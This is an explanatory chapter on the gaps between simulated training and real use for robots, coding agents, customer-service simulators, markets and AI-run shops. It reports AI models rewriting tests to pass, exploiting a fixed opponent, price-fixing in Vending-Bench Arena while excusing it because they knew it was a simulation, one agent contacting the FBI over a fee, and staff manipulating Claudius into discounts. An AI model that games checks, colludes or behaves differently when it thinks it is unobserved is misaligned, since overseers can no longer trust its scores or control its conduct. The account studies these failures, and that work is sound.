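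Waymo's safety dashboard reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. Three is a small number, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the true crash count were twice as high, the reduction would still be 88%. Deaths are harder to compare because American roads average only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so Waymo's 220 million miles are too few to measure a difference.

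The figures apply only to urban roads mapped in advance, because analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive nowhere else. They also do not separate the contribution of simulation from those of the maps, the sensors and years of real driving. They do include other people's real reactions to the cars, which developers have to estimate in any simulator. Those reactions could still change as more people become used to robotaxis.

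### Stepping out in front of a cautious car

Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by stepping into the road at 10 points and being hit at −1,000. If drivers stop 95% of the time, stepping out is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 points, so the pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi stops 99.9% of the time, stepping out is worth about 9 points, so the pedestrian goes. The break-even point is about 99%, and a small improvement in the car's reliability near it could change people's behaviour a lot. Drivers face a similar choice when deciding whether to cut in front of the car.

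The car's passengers lose time whenever this happens, but a collision would be bad for everyone, so the two sides' interests only partly conflict. The guard's coin toss wouldn't work here, because a robotaxi company can't decide at random whether to brake for someone in the road.

Gigaflow's training leaves this problem out. Its designers wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without other people's cooperation, but that is also the kind of driver others can most safely push in front of. The simulated drivers had little opportunity to learn to pick out cautious cars, because they could not observe another car's reward weights and had no memory of how it had behaved earlier. On real roads, people can easily recognize robotaxis and remember how they behaved in earlier encounters.

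Crash figures can't measure this kind of exploitation, because a car that brakes in time doesn't crash. A direct test would compare how often people step out or cut in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same places, and check whether the difference grows as people get used to the fleet. Neither Waymo's crash comparisons nor these simulator studies do that. If the difference were large, a city could respond with more railings, signals and fines. That would extend the envelope and make the street easier to simulate, but pedestrians would have less freedom to cross where they like.

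## Software, proofs and simulated users

Some software tasks don't require an imitation of the real environment, because the program that scores an AI system during training is the same one that people rely on afterwards. The clearest example is a *proof checker*, which tests whether every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to a practice attempt and to a published result. The one-step error e is therefore zero, which leaves only sampling error.

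AI has advanced very quickly under these conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a Lean version finished one day after the proof.

A checker also makes failed attempts nearly harmless. Suppose a policy proves a theorem in only one attempt out of 100. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and the checker identifies the proof that works. A robot on a ledge can't retry like this, because it could fall. But the checker confirms only that the formal statement has been proved, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

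A program's tests can also behave identically in training and in use. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct result. SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of real programming tasks scored this way. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Unlike a proof, though, tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

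### A model that sets its own problems

An exact check supplies the reward, but someone still has to supply the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model do both jobs, with the programming language Python as the checker. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. The training system discards any program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise it stores the program, the input and the output together.
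3. The model receives part of this record and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and the model earns rewards both for solving problems and for setting useful ones.

If the model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, setting that problem earns

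1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1.

Setting a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, while setting one it gets right in seven of eight earns 0.125. Impossible problems earn nothing, as in PAIRED. That rule only partly addresses Noam Brown's worry about a model that asks the solver to multiply 30-digit numbers. If the solver occasionally gets the answer right, setting the problem earns nearly the full reward, even if nobody learns much from it.

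Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program, which simply returned its input. For a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that was already specialized in code, the average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on outside mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on outside programming tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. The combined average rose more for larger models, by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

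The "zero" in the title refers to the problems, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that this kind of training can't add knowledge beyond what the model already has and what the checker's rules imply. They compare the model to a person whose only contact with the world is Python, who could master every detail of the language but would never learn how people organize a large piece of software.

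*SPIRAL* replaces the problem-setter with an opponent. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the rules of each game determine the winner. Some roles have an advantage, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe, so training keeps a separate average result for each role in each game and rewards the model for beating that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

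Training on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the model had practised no problems from those subjects. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less. The learner's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

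Some habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. The model worked through possibilities case by case in about 72% of its game reasoning late in training and in 71% of its mathematical solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less, appearing in 78% of the game reasoning and 28% of the solutions. Two models that had already received more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points on the reasoning tests. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from teaching a model with little earlier training to reason at length, which other methods can also do.

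### Breaking code in order to repair it

Wei and colleagues applied self-play to real software projects, so that the model could learn from code people wrote. The model starts with a project's code and the other software needed to run it, but no list of known bugs and no instructions for running the tests.

In its first role, the model explores the project, works out how to run the tests, and then introduces a bug. It may delete a large piece of code or undo an old improvement from the project's history. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. An automatic procedure checks that the original code passed the tests and that the broken code fails some of them. It also restores each altered file in turn to check that every change contributes to the bug.

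The same model then has to repair the code, with the removed tests as its only description of what the code should do. It earns +1 if all the original tests pass and −1 otherwise. When a repair fails, the half-repaired code can become a new problem. Such code resembles the mistakes programmers make more closely than code with a block missing does.

The designers had to close some loopholes. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files, since the model could otherwise pass by rewriting the tests. It also deletes the project's history, where the model might find the correct code. A model can exploit such loopholes just as it can exploit mishandled collisions in a physics simulator.

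Self-play improved the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model did better than a version that practised on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests supplied by people. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, although the model saw no such descriptions during self-play.

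The results depended on which bugs the model trained on. When Wei and colleagues just asked the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial changes to a single line, and training on these bugs worked least well. Training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs also worked less well than continuing to create new ones. Rewarding the model for creating bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn much from it about what makes a bug useful.

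Software projects therefore provide plenty of practice, and other developers already generate coding tasks by the tens of thousands. But the same tests supplied both the training reward and the final score, so these results can't show whether the repairs were good in ways the tests don't measure.

### Patches that pass the tests

A project's *maintainers* can judge this because they decide which proposed changes, or *patches*, become part of the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

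Because reviewers don't always agree, even about good work, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% approval scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers.

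Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem, even though they passed every test. Between Anthropic's models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the approval rate hardly changed, but fewer patches failed the tests and more failed only on quality. The next Anthropic model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mostly on quality.

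METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved a lot since 2025. The figure of one half should not be applied to current agents, but the tests still leave out the same things.

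Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions, and others are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken ones. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers but later withdrew the recommendation.

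A project can fix most of these problems by adding tests and correcting its instructions. Maintainers' standards are less stable than a test suite, and METR notes that they may shift as agents write and review more of the code. If a project receives hundreds of AI-written patches a week, its maintainers might become stricter about small flaws, or they might read the patches less closely.

### Four places where a gap can open

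If a maintainer rejects a patch that passed its tests, the simulated and real tasks have different criteria for success. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between an agent's training and its use by which part of a Markov decision process differs. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue there that developers of language-model agents keep rediscovering problems that roboticists have studied for years. For each kind of difference, the table gives an example for a robot and one for a software agent, with a test that would expose the difference in the software.

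| Gap | Robot | Software agent | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The real camera is noisier than the simulated one | Requests contain typing errors, irrelevant text or another language | Reword the request without changing the right action |
| Action | Motors carry out commands late or inexactly | Several tools have similar names or overlapping uses | Add a decoy tool with the same name |
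| Transition | The floor has less grip than expected | A tool times out or returns incomplete data | Make the first request fail, then check whether the agent recovers |
| Reward | The score ignores energy use | The score ignores delays and fees | Offer two tools that do the same job at different prices |

Their main example is an observation gap. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent picks the right tool but enters the city's name in Chinese characters. The tool accepts only English names, so the request fails.

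Liu and colleagues report error rates from an earlier study of five models. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 5.5% to 46.5%. A developer who compared the two models only in English would have chosen Qwen, which made many more errors than GPT-5 in Chinese. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less text exists in Igbo, so a weak grasp of Chinese is unlikely to fully explain the errors in that language.

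More practice with English requests would not have revealed this problem, but it is easy to fix once someone notices it, because the tool follows a fixed convention. Developers can train the agent on requests in many languages, a form of domain randomization, or change the tool to accept Chinese names. Many software gaps are similarly easy to fix. Differences between simulated and real users are harder to correct, since no document specifies how an impatient customer will answer a question.

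### Customers played by language models

Developers who want an agent to practise customer service usually have another language model play the customer. The widely used benchmark τ-bench works this way. The simulated customer receives a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change orders but has to follow the company's policies. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the expected result and records a success or a failure.

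Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. They played the same roles in all 165 airline and retail tasks and talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then compared 31 language models with the people the models were supposed to imitate.

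Their likeness index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts. Four of these measure habits of conversation. If a habit appears at rate m in the simulator and h in people, its score is

100 × 2·min(m, h)/(m + h).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's. The score for politeness is therefore 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

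A fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human customers. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference in success rate at each level, and subtract the average difference from 100. The last part compares how simulated and human customers rate the agent in a survey after each conversation, and the score falls as the simulator's answers move away from people's.

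The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available Chinese model. People did not score 100 either, because the researchers calculated their score by comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style of conversation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How much customers reveal, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Doubts and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
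| Frustration and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later was not sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in complete sentences and finished in three. When agents made mistakes, people tended to become curt or accusing, whereas simulators more often apologized and suggested another approach.

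This made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher rates, up to 77.8%. The simulators also rated the agent too highly in the survey. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%.

A simulator that produces a lower success rate is not necessarily more realistic. Four models built specially to imitate people produced rates below 63.6%, but their likeness scores were also low, from 46.9 to 67.2. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the instructions for their roles. Within the GPT family, more capable models tended to be more realistic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

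Asking a simulator to behave more like a person can backfire. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and object to mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The database check also had weaknesses. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement arose because the check could not recognize when an agent had correctly refused a request. Participants can also be wrong, since a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order. Still, an agent trained only on the database check would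 learn little about what customers thought of it.

### Too high on some tasks and too low on others

Two months earlier, in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. They used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

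With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The simulation had therefore understated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones.

The simulation greatly underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks but slightly overestimated its average across all 18 tasks, which was 50.0% in simulation and 45.2% with Americans. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so this result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators usually inflate success.

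The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks probably exaggerated the pattern. If a score of 0% is wrong, it must be too low, and if a score of 100% is wrong, it must be too high. With only five runs, chance also produces some of these extreme scores. An agent that really succeeds at a task 30% of the time with a simulated customer will still fail all five runs about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the average result across all their simulators, which reduces this effect. The two studies also used different agents and different selections of tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

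But luck is unlikely to be the full explanation, because conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misunderstand instructions or leave things out, which can make an easy task fail. Simulated customers follow their instructions more exactly, so the result depends more on whether the agent can carry out a precise request. On a hard task, a person may reach the goal by a route that the simulated customer never tries.

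Results also depended on who took part. With white speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts, almost exactly the simulated average. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded in 39.4%, and with those aged 55 and over in 33.4%. Even for the group whose average matched, the simulated success rates were off by about 12 points at a typical level of difficulty, an error that a developer checking only the overall average would have missed.

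Changing the simulated customer also changed the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When Seshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4o, as the customer, to use fewer polite expressions, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The simulated results came closer to those for several groups they had represented badly, including Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but moved further from those for speakers of Standard American English. This would be expected if no single simulated customer can represent everyone.

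Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Developers could also use separate human conversations to help improve the simulators, as long as they don't reuse those conversations for the final test.

Even these human tests leave out most of the ways customers adapt. The participants were playing roles, had no money of their own at stake, and attempted each task once. Someone who uses the same service every month may learn which phrases get a quick refund and share them with friends, and some customers will lie to get a refund.

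## Markets, shops and attackers

A customer who learns which phrases get a quick refund is profiting from an agent's habits. Traders profit from each other's habits in the same way, but they do it with more money and keep much better records, which can be used to estimate how much less a profitable pattern earns once other people know about it.

### Published patterns in stock returns

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff collected 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later stock returns, such as a share's recent gains or the size of the company. For each one, they calculated the returns from buying the fifth of shares with the best expected performance and betting against the worst fifth. They compared these returns across three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap before publication (nearly five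 years on average), and the years after publication.

A trading strategy can perform worse than expected because the original pattern was partly luck. A researcher who tests 1,000 useless characteristics at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 that seem to work. This overfitting shows up as soon as the strategy is tested on new data, even if nobody has read the study. A strategy can also perform worse because readers start trading on it, which mostly happens after publication.

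| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated change from original period |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.582% | |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 0.402% | −26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | −58% |

The estimated changes come from a regression that compares each strategy with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the changes in the simple averages. By these estimates, overfitting accounts for at most 26 points of the 58-point fall, and possibly less, since some traders probably saw early drafts. The response to publication accounts for at least 32 points. Trading volume in the affected shares also rose after publication, as did bets against the shares predicted to do badly. When McLean and Pontiff allowed for changes that affected all the strategies in the same month, they still found a fall of 53%.

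The strategies with the highest original returns lost the most. This fits the claim that exploiting a pattern weakens it, but luck would produce the same result, because the highest original returns are also likely to be the ones most inflated by luck.

A trading agent trained on past prices is practising in a replay, like a car tested in recorded traffic. Its developer can hold back the most recent years to check for overfitting, but those prices also date from before anyone was trading on what the agent discovered. Suppose trading costs 0.3 percentage points a month. With the average returns above, the agent would earn 0.282% a month in training and 0.102% in the held-back years, then lose 0.036% a month once other traders had responded.

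Trading firms don't publish their agents' rules, so the 58% figure is not a forecast for a private strategy. Rivals would have to find the pattern themselves or infer it from the agent's orders, which could take longer unless they are training similar agents on the same price history.

### Pricing algorithms

Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied simple Q-learning programs that repeatedly set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Each responded to a price cut by cutting its own price, then gradually returned to the high price, so undercutting was unprofitable. Trivedi and colleagues cite the result as an example of collective harm.

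These programs had learned alongside one another, and a seller with different habits might undercut them and take their customers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, and used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't show exactly how the software kept prices up.

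### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could run a simple business for months. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In their simulation, an agent running a vending machine starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, a language model sets a normal price, a normal level of sales and how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusts for the day, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. The customers can decline to buy but can't ask for a discount. A language model also writes the suppliers' emails.

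The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task for five hours. But the model sold nothing in its worst run. In another failure, though nobody had tricked it, the model assumed that a delivery had arrived early, could not stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

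### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a similar agent a real shop to manage in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message it and immediately began trying to make it misbehave.

Customers talked Claudius into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving some goods away. According to Anthropic, an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but began offering them again within days.

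Claudius also made mistakes when nobody was trying to exploit it. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop lost money overall, with the largest losses coming from tungsten cubes. Employees ordered the cubes as a joke and pressed for low prices, but Claudius also quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

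The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the chief executive may have done more harm than good, partly because it used the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots.

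By the end of the second phase, the business had few loss-making weeks, partly because employees had grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. The number of discounts therefore depended on the customers' interest as well as the agent's skill. In one of the new tricks, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had been elected to the job.

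The agents also made mistakes when nobody was deceiving them. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases. To Vima, which reprinted the newspaper's account, says the business was bankrupt after three weeks. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The trial showed that success with one group of people didn't carry over to another, although journalists looking for a story are more determined than most customers.

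These results don't strictly measure a sim-to-real gap, because the simulated and real shops used different models and tasks. They do show why a high score in the original Vending-Bench could not predict how Claudius would handle requests for discounts. Sales were also too low to show much about profitability. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven real machines had taken just over $14,000 in total, before costs.

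### Adding dishonest suppliers and rivals

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation that lasts a year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, TechFeed reports. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

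Newer models were not always harder to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also made ordinary management errors, such as leaving its machine mostly empty and refusing to lower prices when sales stopped. It did better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its records more often. Some of its losses to fraud may therefore have come from forgetting earlier events.

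*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can perform poorly even without an adversary. The study used sales records from 99 real vending machines to build a simulation in which an agent runs 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan. A fixed stock-control rule made 211,000, and four other language models made between 92,000 and 148,000. One of them, Kimi K3, repeatedly ordered the same bundle of 21 products, including some that weren't selling. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

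The simulator reproduced total sales in a later eight-week period to within 0.7%, but only at standard prices. Shi and colleagues chose the customers' price sensitivity themselves and did not check it against real behaviour. Since the agent sets the prices, it can move outside the conditions in which the simulator has been shown to work.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version, several models run competing machines and can email one another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had made over $4,000 more when it ran a business without these rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

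Other models kept to their agreements for longer. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after reaching a deal, and threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut it. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and sometimes justified its conduct on the grounds that the simulation allowed it. A model might therefore behave differently in a real shop, whether it fixed prices in the simulation or refused to.

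### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Rent would account for $30,000 of that loss if it came out of Luna's budget.

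Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and it excused all 27 late arrivals. The employees may not have been trying to exploit Luna, but its leniency could still encourage lateness. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel, which was a plain error. In August 2026, it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder.

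Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an encouraging account of the café's first two weeks, but some early customers may have come out of curiosity, and two weeks is too short to show how staff, suppliers and regular customers will adapt.

### Why fixed tests overstate a defence

Security teams often test a defence against a collection of known attacks. The score is an average over that collection, but a real attacker can keep trying different attacks and use whichever works best.

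Suppose defence A always stops 99 of 100 known attacks and never stops the hundredth, while defence B stops each attack 90% of the time. A scores 99% on a fixed test of all 100 attacks and B scores 90%, but B is the better defence against attackers who adapt. Once they discover A's weakness, they all use it and A stops nothing, while B still stops 90% of single attempts.

Repeated attempts weaken B too. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 has an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Retries help an attacker just as they help an AI searching for a proof, so a defender also has to notice failed attempts and limit how many anyone can make.

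Developers can make a fixed test even less informative by adjusting the defence until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Similarly, KataGo's defences stopped the original attacker but not newly trained ones. It is better to give attackers a stated amount of time and computing power to study the defence, and then report how often they succeed.

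### Practice networks

A cyber range is an isolated computer network where people or AI agents can practise attack and defence. In *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques*, Nack and Bastian (2024) criticize existing training for relying on fixed scenarios and a limited set of challenges. They found little research on whether skills learned in simulated networks carry over to real ones.

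A range without active defenders is an indifferent environment, because nobody responds when an intruder makes progress. If an attacking agent has to complete 20 steps and succeeds at each with 95% probability, it reaches its goal in 36% of attempts. If a defender also has a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the agent at each step, its success rate falls to 13%. The undefended range would make the attacker look nearly three times as successful. Similarly, a defending agent that faces only scripted intruders may look better than it is. Running the same agent on the same network with and without human opponents would measure the difference directly.

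### How long a pattern lasts

Many patterns last long enough to be worth learning, even where others can profit by responding to them. Published stock-market patterns kept 42% of their original returns on average. Returns stayed close to their level just before publication for the first two years afterward, then fell further in the third and fourth. McLean and Pontiff caution that these yearly estimates are less certain than the overall averages.

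Returns after publication were higher for shares that were hard to trade or risky to hold, because the difficulty and risk discouraged other traders from exploiting the pattern. The same obstacles would reduce a trading agent's profit, so a pattern that survives may not be worth much to anyone.

Employees quickly found that they could get discounts from Claudius just by messaging it. Betting against an overpriced share is harder because it ties up money and can lose more before the price corrects. An agent that can learn a market pattern in a week may therefore have years to use it, but its developers need to keep checking live returns to see when the pattern fades.

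## Whether more simulated training closes the gap

A developer who finds a gap between simulated and real scores can usually run more simulated training. They could train the AI for longer in the same simulator, use a wider variety of simulators, switch to a more faithful one, or mix simulated practice with more real data. The gap consists of sampling error and model error, and each option affects it differently.

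| What the developer adds | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More practice in one simulator | Sampling error | All model error |
| More varied simulators | Damage from errors that differ between the simulators | Errors that all the simulators share |
| A more faithful simulator | Model error in whatever the developer improves | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| More real data | Model error, including errors that nobody has noticed | Anything that changes after the recording |

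### More practice or more variety

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compares practice with variety for language-model agents. In it, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as mathematics with a Python tool, software repair and using websites. They increased one ingredient up to 32-fold while holding the others fixed. They measured failure as *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fitted the curve

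*L* = *K*·*D*^(−α) + *L*∞.

*D* is the amount of the ingredient, *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of it removes, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as *D* increases. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code.

| Ingredient | α | Fall in the removable loss with 32 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 32% |
| Different tasks | 0.26 | 59% |
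| Different environments | 0.41 | 76% |

Increasing the number of repeated attempts helped least, even though it was the only change that required generating 32 times as much text. The ingredients ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task. Adding tasks hardly helped when there were few environments.

How the training environments differ from one another also matters. In software repair experiments, He and colleagues kept the total at 64 environments but replaced 64 versions of one project with eight versions of each of eight projects. Success on unseen projects rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Changing only the starting state of an otherwise identical environment added almost nothing.

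A final test with a larger model compared ways of dividing the same amount of computing. Using nearly all of it for repeated attempts gave a success rate of 42.9%, while the split chosen from the paper's curves gave 51.3%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for the leading models. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also argues, in more general terms, that agents need to train under many different sets of rules, not just on more tasks under one set.

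### Environments by the thousand

Real online services are poorly suited to training, because an agent learning to shop might place thousands of orders. Developers therefore ask language models to write imitation services. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 project with 400 environments and a 2026 project with more than 45,000, built from over 10,000 software projects. In the larger project, each doubling of the number of environments added about the same number of points to scores on SWE-bench Verified.

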